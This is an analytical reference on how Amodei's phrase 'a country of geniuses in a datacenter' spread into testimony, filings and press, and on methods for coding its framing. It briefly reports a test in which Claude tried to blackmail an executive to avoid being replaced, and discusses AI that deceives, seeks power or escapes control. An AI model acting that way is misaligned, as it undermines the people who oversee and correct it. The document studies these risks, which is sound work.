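# "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" and other AI company phrases in policy debate

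## The question, the terms and the rules for judging a quotation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an October 2024 essay. It is his shorthand for what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are more capable than top human experts in most fields, can act on their own, and run in very many copies. It is the best known of the lab-coined phrases, which are phrases that an AI developer or its leaders first circulated or gave their current public meaning. Some of these phrases have since appeared in testimony, speeches, the press and company filings to government.

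In June 2025 Amodei's colleague Jack Clark used the phrase before a committee of the US House of Representatives. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), offered members "a useful conceptual framework" for powerful AI, which was to think of it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He put the words in quotation marks and did not name Amodei. Someone who read only that sentence would learn that the coming systems will be very clever and very numerous, but not whether to welcome them, fear them, or make sure that America has them before China does. Clark gives his views on all of this elsewhere in the document, but the phrase is much easier to repeat than the rest of his testimony. For each use of the phrase, we therefore need to establish what the listener received besides the image.

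### The companies and the documents

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, covered his May 2025 appearance before a Senate committee for a technology-policy site. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), a commentary from a legal-technology group, Amodei trained as a biophysicist, became vice president of research at OpenAI, and left with his sister Daniela to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Clark also once led policy at OpenAI. People who have worked together tend to share a vocabulary, so a likeness between the two companies' definitions is weak evidence that either copied the other.

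A policy submission is a document that a company sends to a government body to influence policy, often in answer to a public request for information. Testimony is what a witness gives to a legislative committee. The witness hands in a written statement, then speaks at the hearing, usually more briefly, and answers members' questions. The House Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet lists "oral testimony" and "prepared testimony" separately for each witness in the printed record of one of its hearings. Members can also send questions afterwards. Clark (2025) replied to some of these in *Questions for the Record*, dated 10 September, eleven weeks after he testified.

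One appearance can therefore leave three texts, which may differ in wording. In the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Clark tells members that powerful AI is "like a country of geniuses in a data center". His written statement showed that the words were borrowed only by putting them in quotation marks, which people in the room could not hear.

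### What it means to frame something

The communication scholar Robert Entman found that researchers often used "framing" as loosely as people do in everyday speech, to mean little more than presentation, and he proposed a stricter definition. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that people frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it, as they see it, and make those parts "more salient", so that the text promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. "Salient" here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. In Entman's example, American reporters who used the Cold War frame singled out certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

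Few texts perform all four functions. Entman says a frame may lack some of them, and a single sentence may perform several or none.

He illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When they described the same two options in terms of deaths, 22 percent chose the first programme, under which 400 people would die.

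Taken alone, Amodei's phrase doesn't define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment or propose a remedy, which are Entman's four functions of framing. But it draws attention to how intelligent and how numerous the AIs are, and leaves out who owns the datacenter, who directs the geniuses and whether they obey. Entman thinks such omissions may guide an audience as much as what a speaker includes.

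Without evidence that audiences hear roughly the same thing in a phrase, a coder (the person who assigns each passage to a category) should record what its words state and leave their tone to studies of readers. One reasonable objection is that tone is part of what words convey. "Genius" is praise, and "country" might make one reader think of a workforce and another of a foreign power. Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson for the point that a single term, such as "affirmative action", can contain a whole frame once enough people accept the term. "Country of geniuses" may become such a term, or may already be one in some circles, but showing this would take evidence of how audiences understand it.

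### Capability, opportunity, rivalry and risk

Four categories are enough to sort most of what people say when they use such phrases.

Capability framing describes how capable a system will be without indicating whether that is good or bad. Clark's sentence about a useful conceptual framework is a clear example. Opportunity framing presents the system as a source of benefits such as growth, cures or national advantage. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee that heard Clark, used it when he showed colleagues a picture of a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke. She could talk again with the help of AI and a brain implant, which he called a miracle.

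Rivalry framing presents the danger as another country getting the system first. For example, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, praised the Trump administration in June 2026 for recognising that "America must win the AI race with China" (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Risk framing presents the system, its misuse or its effects as a source of harm. Senator Bernie Sanders used it at length in a February 2026 speech, reproduced in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He warned of massive job losses and of loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

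A coder who enters "risk" has to name the harm. Job losses and loss of control call for different policies, and a tally that lumps them together would hide which one a speaker meant. If the speaker mentions only "risks", the coder enters "risk, harm unspecified".

A statement of great capability is a warning only if it also makes a claim about harm. Some people who hear that millions of tireless geniuses are on the way will see a danger, but they have to infer it, because the phrase doesn't mention one. The same ability can be a premise in quite different arguments. Clark makes this point himself when he writes that a good biologist can also make biological weapons. Skill at biology can support a hope of cures, a fear of weapons, or a demand to get ahead of China. To argue for any of these, a speaker has to add who would use the skill, for what, and who would suffer or gain.

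Entman agrees that people can supply what a text leaves out, including a cause or remedy it never mentions. He doubts that they usually do, because on most political matters people are not that well informed or mentally active. Members of Congress at a hearing on AI may do better than the average newspaper reader, but the burden of proof is still on anyone who claims that the members heard a warning nobody stated.

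One use of a phrase can take several codes, and often should. Clark describes a test in which Claude, playing an assistant at a fictional company, tried in some scenarios to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. He then says of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The passage is about both loss of control and rivalry, so a coder who had to choose one would misreport him.

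### The order of work

To trace a phrase, the researcher establishes the source wording, searches each venue, decides whether each use derives from the source, codes its framing and compares the results, in that order. Any inferences about effects come last. Researchers decide whether a use derives from the source before coding it because, if they coded it first, they would be tempted to include passages that support the conclusion they want.

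Fixing the source wording means writing down the exact words and what they referred to. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists six properties of powerful AI and then writes, "We could summarize this as a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'." The word "this" refers to the list, so the phrase began as a summary of abilities. The original spells "datacenter" as one word.

The spelling of "datacenter" affects what a search finds. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript, the image occurs three times. A search for Amodei's exact words finds none of them, because the transcript has "data center" as two words. Correcting the spelling finds one. "Country of geniuses" finds two but misses a witness who said "country full of geniuses". Only "geniuses" finds all three. One of the three is printed as "geniuses and a data center", where "and" is very likely a mishearing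 of "in" (the same transcript has "ship controls" where the speaker plainly meant chips). A researcher should therefore search for the rarest single word and read every result, and should also record which collections were searched, with what words and on what date, so that readers can tell what was covered when a search finds nothing.

The results should include sources in which the phrase does not appear. Counting only the hits is probably the easiest mistake to make in this kind of work, because a search engine returns only hits. In his speech, for example, Sanders quotes Amodei by name twice, once on AI becoming better than humans at essentially everything and once on AI as a general substitute for human labour, but he never mentions a country of geniuses. A count of the phrase would leave out this speech, although it is one of the longer discussions of Amodei's predictions on the Senate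 floor and Sanders names many harms in it. Someone relying on that count could wrongly conclude that Amodei's warnings had not reached the Senate, when Sanders had based warnings on Amodei's other statements. To measure how often people choose this phrase, a researcher also needs the cases in which they discussed the same predictions in different words.

### Does the use descend from the source?

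The rules for descent sort each candidate by the evidence that ties it to Amodei's essay.

Exact wording is the strongest evidence of quotation. The six words "country of geniuses in a datacenter" are too unusual a sequence to be a coincidence, and spelling differences such as "data center" do not count against a match. Clark's written statement therefore qualifies as a quotation, even though he gives no credit. It does not count as uptake, which is use of a phrase by someone outside the company that coined it, because Clark co-founded Anthropic. His use is evidence of what the company chose to tell Congress.

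A variant keeps the image and changes some of the words. At the same hearing Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, spoke of "a country full of geniuses in a data center" inventing new missiles and missile defences. This counts as uptake, and Beall credited the phrase to Clark with the words "as my friend Jack mentioned". Nothing in the remark suggests that he took it directly from the essay.

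In an attributed paraphrase, the speaker uses new words but says whose idea it is. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's phrase and then explains that "what he means is" machines with Nobel-level genius across many fields. The attribution links the paraphrase to the original phrase, even when the two share hardly any words. For example, a forum post titled *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans* describes a "continent of PhD-level intelligences" that bad actors might seize. It counts as a descendant only because its writer is openly responding to Amodei's essay.

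A resemblance is independent when there is no such link. Krishnamoorthi told the committee that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". This definition shares two of Amodei's properties, superior ability and independent action. But Krishnamoorthi spoke before Clark, credited nobody and used a term that Amodei says he dislikes. OpenAI's charter, which Sanders read out in his speech, combines much the same two ideas in the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ideas this common have many possible sources. A resemblance is therefore presumed independent unless a researcher has a footnote, a draft, a credit or similar evidence of a link.

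### How much text to read

The code given to a phrase depends on how much of the surrounding text the coder reads. The coding window is the text the coder uses to judge the phrase. This window can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole document. Coding Clark's written statement with four different windows gives three different results.

| Window | What it contains besides the phrase | Codes |
|---|---|---|
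| The sentence | The term "powerful AI" | Capability |
| The paragraph | A "major advancement beyond today's capabilities" | Capability |
| That paragraph and the next | A forecast of late 2026 or early 2027; America as "well positioned"; unnamed "risks" | Capability; arguably opportunity; risk, harm unspecified |
| The whole document | The race with China; biological weapons; the blackmail test; plans for wider federal use of AI | Capability; rivalry; risk (misuse, loss of control); opportunity |

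None of the four windows is the correct one. The sentence is the best guide to what survives when someone quotes Clark elsewhere, while the document is the best guide to what Clark meant and what a careful committee member could have read. A researcher must state which window they used, because "Clark used the phrase with a warning" and "Clark used the phrase without one" are both defensible until the reader knows how much of the text the coder considered.

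The window should also cover text before and after the quotation. In its summary of the hearing, the newsletter Nimitz Tech uses the phrase in a sentence about ability and dates, and mentions the need to get safety right in the sentence before. A coder who read only from the quotation onward would miss the mention of safety.

Sometimes the narrowest window is enough to judge a quotation. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The phrase and the harm are in the same sentence, so the code is risk on any reading. Amodei had written a second essay by then, and it would be a mistake to read its tone into uses of the phrase from 2025.

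The same mistake is more tempting with the first essay. Amodei is well known for talking about danger, and a coder who knows this may read a warning into every quotation of him. But a listener who hears a witness quote six words does not hear the rest of the essay. Even the full essay might not supply a warning, since its subtitle is *How AI Could Transform the World for the Better* and Amodei describes it as an attempt to sketch the upside "if everything goes right". The coder therefore has to ignore anything they know about the source that does not appear inside the window.

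Comparing uses then requires the same window of text around each one. A five-page statement will mention a risk somewhere almost regardless of its purpose, but a headline has no room to. If a researcher codes whole documents of testimony but only the headlines of news stories, the press will look careless compared with the witnesses, mostly because of the method. Separating the company's own uses from other people's also keeps Anthropic's framing from being mixed up with what others made of it.

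### From shared words to influence

Even a complete trace that finds an exact match in a legislator's speech shows where the words came from but very little about their effect. Framing researchers treat the two as separate questions. De Vreese, in *News framing*, distinguishes frame-building, which is how frames emerge, from frame-setting, which is the interplay between frames in the media and what audiences already think. Entman likewise warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

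The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript makes it very unlikely that Clark's image persuaded Beall, although Beall repeated it and shared Clark's concern about systems that people cannot control. Beall gave his opening statement before Clark gave his, and in it he had already asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. He later used Clark's image to express part of the view he already held. Showing that a phrase influenced someone would require different evidence, such as a legislator who changed position and said why, drafts of a speech from before and after a briefing, or experiments that give one group of readers a metaphor and another group a plain description.

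## What the phrase meant in its author's essays

Before asking what AI might do for medicine or poverty, Amodei set down what kind of AI he had in mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published on his own website in October 2024, he assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon and tried to describe the five to ten years after that. He defined powerful AI by six properties (Anthropic later sent the White House a shortened version):

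1. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
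3. It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks on a task, as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
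6. The copies can each do something different or work together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

The "millions" figure is based on the size Amodei expected computer clusters to reach by about 2027. He says in a footnote that the speed is roughly what AI systems had already reached in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He also warns that slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back.

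The phrase that follows the list covers only some of its properties. "Geniuses" refers to the intelligence, "country" to the copies and their cooperation, and "datacenter" to where they run and their lack of a body. The phrase leaves out the speed, the internet access and the weeks of unsupervised work. Someone who knows only the phrase could picture several million brilliant advisers waiting for a question, although Amodei had specifically said that powerful AI does more than answer questions. The missing properties are just as important to people hoping for faster cancer research as to people worried about loss of control, so omitting them makes the phrase vaguer rather than more optimistic.

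Amodei used the image three more times in the essay, twice when discussing how much a country of geniuses could get done. He argued that it could not transform the world in days, because cells grow at their own pace, data are sometimes missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws change slowly, and physics sets limits. He also rejected the view that extra intelligence would add very little. He applied the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence. Marginal returns are how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays fixed. He guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century". In this argument the country of geniuses is an input to production, like labour or capital.

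### Risk in the 2024 essay

Amodei opens the essay by saying that he thinks and talks about AI's risks a lot, and that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He then gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate action can greatly change the risks. Second, an AI company that dwells on benefits sounds like a propagandist. Third, people who describe the world after AGI can sound like prophets leading their followers to salvation. Fourth, writing about radical futures often has a science-fiction tone that makes readers take the claims less seriously.

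He wrote the essay despite these four reasons not to, because he thought that fear was not enough to motivate people and that they also needed something to fight for. He wanted an inspiring vision of the future as well as "a plan to fight fires".

After the introduction, the warnings are scattered and mostly concern what people might do with AI. In the section on poverty, Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries. He is considerably more pessimistic in the section on governance, where he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace and thinks it will probably enable much better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips, which frames AI as a rivalry as well as a risk. In the section on work, he says that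 most or all people may eventually be unable to contribute much to the economy.

Loss of control gets much less space. Amodei chose to write about a world in which AI is aligned, meaning that it shares its developers' intentions. When he lists the limits on what intelligence can do, he remarks that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in parentheses that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks".

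None of these passages falls between the start of the definition and the phrase that sums it up, so even someone who quoted Amodei more carefully than most, by copying the entire definition, would copy no warning. The phrase comes closest to a stated harm in its last appearance, in the section on work. Amodei says there that the human economy may continue to make sense a little past the point where a country of geniuses exists, but in the next paragraph he says that this won't last. Coding only the sentence that contains the phrase would classify the passage as reassuring, even though the two paragraphs together warn about people's livelihoods.

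### Country, geniuses, datacenter

Each of the three nouns has associations that go beyond the list. A country has a population and some way of coordinating it, which fits Amodei's millions of cooperating copies well. Countries also have interests, borders and armies. The 2024 definition includes nothing like these, but a committee that works on foreign threats may think of them anyway.

The geniuses can also belong to a foreign power rather than being one themselves. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, quoted by 404 Media, Amodei argued that if China could obtain millions of chips, both it and the United States would have what he had called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". Here the geniuses are a national asset, and the foreign power to worry about is China. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used the image in the same way in a February 2026 interview with Amodei, one part of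 which is titled "Why can't China and America both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter?" Someone who fears the geniuses themselves will probably want to inspect or slow them wherever they are, while someone who fears their owner may want to build more of them at home. The word "country" fits both fears, which may be part of its appeal in Washington.

"Geniuses" is the flattering word in the phrase. The definition compares the AI with Nobel Prize winners, and Amodei dedicated the essay to the winners of the 2024 chemistry prize. Strictly, the word describes ability, not character. Amodei himself has since given the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But most people presumably think first of Einstein when they hear "genius." The word also presents the copies of the AI as people, whom listeners expect to have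 ordinary human motives.

According to the list, the copies have internet access and can control machines elsewhere. This makes their containment much less certain than the word "datacenter" suggests. A datacenter is a building with an owner, an address and an electricity supply that somebody can presumably cut off.

### Is the image alarming in itself?

The best evidence that the image can lead a person to think about loss of control comes from readers who were alarmed by the optimistic essay. *Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, the forum post that changed "country" to "continent", asks how such intelligences would react on finding that they lived in a datacenter run by less intelligent beings. It asks whether they would work only on the problems they were given, or try to take control of the building. Amodei had barely touched on the subject,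 so the image itself may have prompted these questions.

For this scenario, the writer had to assume that the intelligences would discover their situation, care about it, and want to protect themselves or live longer. The writer's other scenario also requires bad actors. Amodei's definition includes none of these things, though it does include the ability to act on such motives if they exist.

Other readers of the same essay interpreted the phrase differently. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a favourable commentary, calls it a "catchy phrase" and likens it to the myth of the genie in a bottle. The comparison suggests great power that is contained and at someone's service, although wishes in such stories often go wrong. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, remembered the phrase as a "country of Einsteins". In his March 2025 blog post *The Einstein AI model*,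 Wolf says he was "totally amazed" when he first read the essay but later decided that much of it was wishful thinking. He worried that the geniuses would disappoint, not that they would take over.

Amodei's comment on the phrase is compatible with all of these reactions. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "very evocative for understanding the implications". He was answering a question about national power, and he had just described the essay as about positive applications. The implications people see in an evocative phrase will depend on the question they started with.

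The few people who chose to write about the essay aren't a representative sample, so their reactions can't establish how a typical legislator hears the phrase. Still, if the phrase were alarming in itself, it should have alarmed more of them. More likely, people take it to mean that something large is coming and decide for themselves how to feel about it. If the phrase is slanted either way, it is probably flattering, because of the word "geniuses".

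### A warning in April 2025

Amodei had already linked the phrase to a danger before 2026. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, his essay of April 2025, argued for more research into the inner workings of AI models, which even their developers largely do not understand. He wrote that systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he was "very concerned" about deploying them without better tools for looking inside. One reason he gave was that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that its behaviour alone might not reveal this.

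The warning comes from the added claim that people will be running such a system without knowing how it works. Amodei then used the phrase in a third way, arguing that export controls could give democracies a lead as they approached the country of geniuses, and that they could devote part of that lead to making it safe. Within about six months of the phrase's first appearance, he had associated it with opportunity, rivalry and loss of control.

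### A literal country

Amodei based his January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the same image. He repeated the 2024 definition in full, including its summary sentence, with only trivial changes in punctuation. He then asked readers to suppose that a "literal" country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, with perhaps 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He asked them to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state and having to decide what to worry about.

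Amodei also treated speed as a strategic advantage. He wrote that because AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", the new country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These figures don't quite match each other, or the 10 to 100 times in the definition he had just repeated. The argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio, but anyone quoting a number should say which passage it came from. The 50 million figure is also an illustration. He introduces it with "say" and does not derive it.

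From this scenario he drew five classes of risk.

Amodei uses "autonomy risks" for what this reference calls loss of control. Under that heading, the adviser asks what the country wants and whether it could dominate the world militarily. Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance if it chose to try, and he compares the worry to past worries about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. He does not think it is bound to try. He rejects the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power as too theoretical, and bases his concern on the strange behaviour that developers have already seen in tests.

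In "misuse for destruction", the country does what it is told, which makes it "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists might hire. Amodei's main fear is biological weapons. He argues that the people who can release a plague today rarely want to, since they tend to be highly trained and have a lot to lose, but that AI could give a disturbed loner the same ability. Partway through this argument he switches from the country to "a genius in everyone's pocket". The new image fits better, because the danger comes from millions of strangers each renting a little of the AI.

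"Misuse for seizing power" is about who owns the datacenter, which the 2024 phrase left open. Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries that host large datacenters and could expropriate them, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. He suggests that if one country's military had sole control of the geniuses, it would outsmart everyone else so thoroughly that a war would resemble one between humans and mice.

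Amodei argues that "economic disruption" could follow even if the new country were entirely peaceful. This is the harm he comes closest to deriving from the phrase itself. He writes that AI will have a very wide range of human mental abilities, as the words "country of geniuses" suggest. When a machine displaces workers, they usually move to similar jobs, but that may not help if AI is taking over those jobs at the same time. He repeats a prediction from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His argument still needs a premise about how labour markets recover, and he acknowledges that some economists and others dispute his view of those markets.

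The fifth class, "indirect effects", covers whatever else might follow from very fast change. His examples include risky changes to human biology, people becoming addicted to AI or letting it direct their lives, and a loss of purpose.

The line about a national security threat that Fortune repeated the day after publication comes from this thought experiment. Amodei presents it as something a competent official's report would probably contain.

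### What he had to add

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Six properties | The same six properties |
| Use of "country" | A summary of the list | The same summary, then a literal new state |
| Population | Millions of copies | 50 million people |
| Whose view the reader takes | Someone estimating how fast science and the economy can move | A national security adviser |
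| Why speed matters | Discoveries come sooner | Other countries cannot keep up |
| What the geniuses want | Mostly assumed to be what we want | Unknown |
| Who controls them | Not stated in the definition | Possibly no one, a terrorist, a dictator, a democracy or a company |

Both essays define the phrase the same way, so whatever turned the image into a warning must have come from outside the definition. Amodei added motives for the geniuses, or a person with bad motives to command them. He added other people who could lose a war or their livelihoods to them. He also gave the reader a job that consists of looking for threats. The same country would look very different, at least at first, to a health minister who learned that 50 million brilliant doctors had arrived and were asking for work.

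Amodei evidently did not expect readers to connect the image of a country with danger unaided. He wrote several paragraphs explaining the connection, and complained that many US policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about. These additions arguably came easily, because people already know that a powerful new state of unknown intentions is a reason to worry, so the word "literal" conveys much of the warning. It is easier to build this warning on a country than on a "very capable software system".

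A quotation can still leave all of this out. The 2026 essay first uses the phrase in a sentence Amodei copied from his 2024 essay, so a coder who read only that sentence would record "capability" for both essays. The first sentence of the thought experiment mentions "the risks of AI", so the coder would record it as "risk, harm unspecified". The essay starts naming harms in the list of questions, about a paragraph later.

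Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast about energy and ecology, read the essay's two metaphors the same way. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) wrote that the country metaphor "communicates scale" and that the stakes come from the other metaphor, adolescence. He was a sympathetic reader and had just gone through all five classes of risk. To convey the scale, he pointed out that 50 million is slightly more than the population of Spain.

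### Objections to the image

Some critics think "geniuses" is the wrong word. Wolf expected current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers", and Fortune (2025) reported that he made the same argument that June. He wrote that he had been an excellent student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He explained that he was good at answering questions but bad at doubting what he had learned. He thought AI models had the same weakness, and that the hard exams used to test them could not reveal it because those exams have known answers.

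Wolf and Amodei both rely on the history of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but took some 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei thinks the delay shows that many discoveries could be made if there were more talented people to make connections. Wolf thinks it shows that the decisive step was to question what everybody thought the system was for, which he did not believe AI could do. The history of CRISPR cannot settle their disagreement, which is about what the machines will be like.

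Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. This claim about the models of early 2025 has held up poorly. In January 2026 Amodei reported that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have gone much further since. But Wolf had already said that he expected AI to produce elegant proofs soon, and that these would not count as the kind of breakthrough he meant, which was more like inventing the game of Go than playing a brilliant move in it.

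Even if Wolf is right about originality, his objection is much stronger against the 2024 use of the image than against the 2026 one. Yes-men would be poor at original science, but someone planning to seize power would want mercenaries who never question an order.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun disputed the forecast's timing. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him telling the VivaTech conference that there would be no country of geniuses in a data center "next year". Amodei had said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and in 2026 he estimated one to two years, again saying it could take longer. Someone can accept the phrase as a description of what companies are trying to build and still agree with LeCun about when they will succeed.

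Another objection is that geniuses in a datacenter have no bodies and so cannot do much harm. Amodei calls this the best counterargument to the idea that they could take over the world. He replies that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new robots. They may not need robots or vehicles, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. The reply is convincing, though limited, and it shows that the word "datacenter" can mislead, because the building holds the computers but does not confine what they do.

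Hagens accepts the image but says it is incomplete, because a country also has a metabolism. It consumes energy, water, copper and concrete, and competes for them with everyone else. He is largely right that Amodei wrote almost nothing about this. Amodei's 2024 list of limits mentioned the minimum energy that computation requires, and in 2026 he treated chips as the main bottleneck. But he dismissed worries about datacenters' water use as misguided and did not discuss the rest. Hagens also says the image leaves out institutions, such as the courts, regulators and company boards that decide how people use the geniuses. That criticism fits the phrase better than the 2026 essay, in which Amodei proposes transparency laws and asks for more scrutiny of AI companies, including his own.

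Amodei himself wrote that "the analogy is not perfect", because the geniuses could have motives ranging from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". Human motives also vary, but within limits that a security adviser understands from long experience.

The word "country" may also mislead in the opposite direction. Fifty million people disagree with one another, and some will usually refuse to go along with a terrible plan, whereas fifty million copies of one model might all go along with it. Amodei similarly doubts that many AI systems could keep each other in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways and may derive them all from a very small number of base models, so the same fault could appear in all of them at once.

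## Phrases in company filings and public statements

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House ten pages of advice on AI policy that used Amodei's phrase twice. The company was responding to the Trump administration's request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and addressed its response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, reported that the request drew over 8,000 submissions and that a senior official in the office had described it as a step towards "American AI dominance". Anthropic (2025) used the same language in its first sentence, which supported the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership in artificial intelligence".

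### Four properties and a phrase

Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would have four properties, which closely follow the first four of Amodei's six: Nobel-level intellect, a digital worker's access to computers and the internet, the ability to work alone, even for weeks, and control of physical equipment through digital connections. In one small change, the AI need only match Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had described a model smarter than them.

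Anthropic then called the phrase "a useful conceptual framework" for thinking about such systems. It described the country of geniuses as a "concentration of intellectual capability" that "fundamentally transforms our understanding of what is possible", and said that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. A footnote cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is certainly the source of the phrase. Clark's written testimony in June repeated "a useful conceptual framework", so he was drawing on the company's March text as well as the essay.

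Anthropic left out Amodei's other two properties, the millions of fast copies and their ability to work separately or together, which are what the word "country" referred to. The phrase summarised the list in the essay, but in the filing it is the only part of the description that suggests more than one machine. The explanation about a "concentration of intellectual capability" would fit a single brilliant system equally well. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter list. But Amodei's arguments about economic and military power depend heavily on the number and speed of the copies, so Anthropic gave the White House the conclusion of those arguments without the premises.

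### How the code changes with the window

A coder who reads only this sentence should code it as "capability", because "what is possible" sounds hopeful but could include a plague as well as a cure. The sentence is a paragraph by itself, so a coder who needs more context has to read the section.

The rest of the definition section adds only the properties, the forecast and the footnote. The next section, where a coder might expect the warning, is headed "Taking the opportunities and risks of powerful AI seriously", but the word "risks" does not occur in its two paragraphs. Anthropic wrote there that the economic and national security implications would be "tremendous", then recommended stronger security frameworks and policies to spread prosperity. It outlined the opportunities as productivity gains and American leadership, but gave no example of a risk.

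Anthropic used the phrase again on page 8, writing that technology equivalent to a "country of geniuses inside a datacenter" would "fundamentally transform our economy". It changed "in" to "inside", so a search for the exact words finds only one of the two uses. The document's next sentence is about ensuring that Americans thrive during the transition, which implies that some might not. Anthropic asked for better data on how workers use AI and how it might change the tax base, but did not mention job losses.

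| Window | Phrase in the definition | Phrase in the passage on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Capability | Capability |
| Section (for the definition, with the section after it) | Capability; opportunity; risk, harm unspecified | Opportunity; risk, harm unspecified |
| Whole document | Capability; opportunity; rivalry; risk (biological and cyber misuse, theft of models) | The same |

A coder using the middle window could reasonably argue that a heading is not a claim, and so not apply "risk" to the definition. Only a coder using the whole document would find a named harm, and the first is on page 3, after Anthropic's recommendations begin.

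### The harms that Anthropic named

Anthropic's most specific warning is about biological weapons. It reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of the work of developing them. In Anthropic's tests, R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distributes freely online, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. Anthropic did not think R1 was dangerous yet, but argued that the government needed to be able to test future models, foreign and domestic. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models with the companies' agreement. It also said that developers should have to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged.

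The warning about cyberattacks is much less detailed. Anthropic said it expected dramatic advances in cybersecurity, as well as in biological weapons, within two to four years, but it did not describe a cyberattack.

The warning about theft is harder to code. Anthropic warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal a model, and that a single theft could badly damage American export controls, because the thief would get what the chip controls were supposed to deny. This is rivalry framing as well as risk framing, since the harm is mostly that an adversary would have the model. Anthropic's proposals on chips also combine the two framings. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, and a closer look at a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence.

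Anthropic used the phrase "serious risks" in the filing's section on electricity, to describe what would happen to "America's technological leadership" if the country failed to build enough power stations. It proposed 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad, where foreign powers could coerce them or steal their models.

Apart from the passage on the economy, every danger in the filing has a human adversary behind it.

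### Control over "highly agentic models"

One request may be an exception. The last of eight recommendations on the security of AI companies is for the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security requirements might be needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". Agentic models act on their own over many steps.

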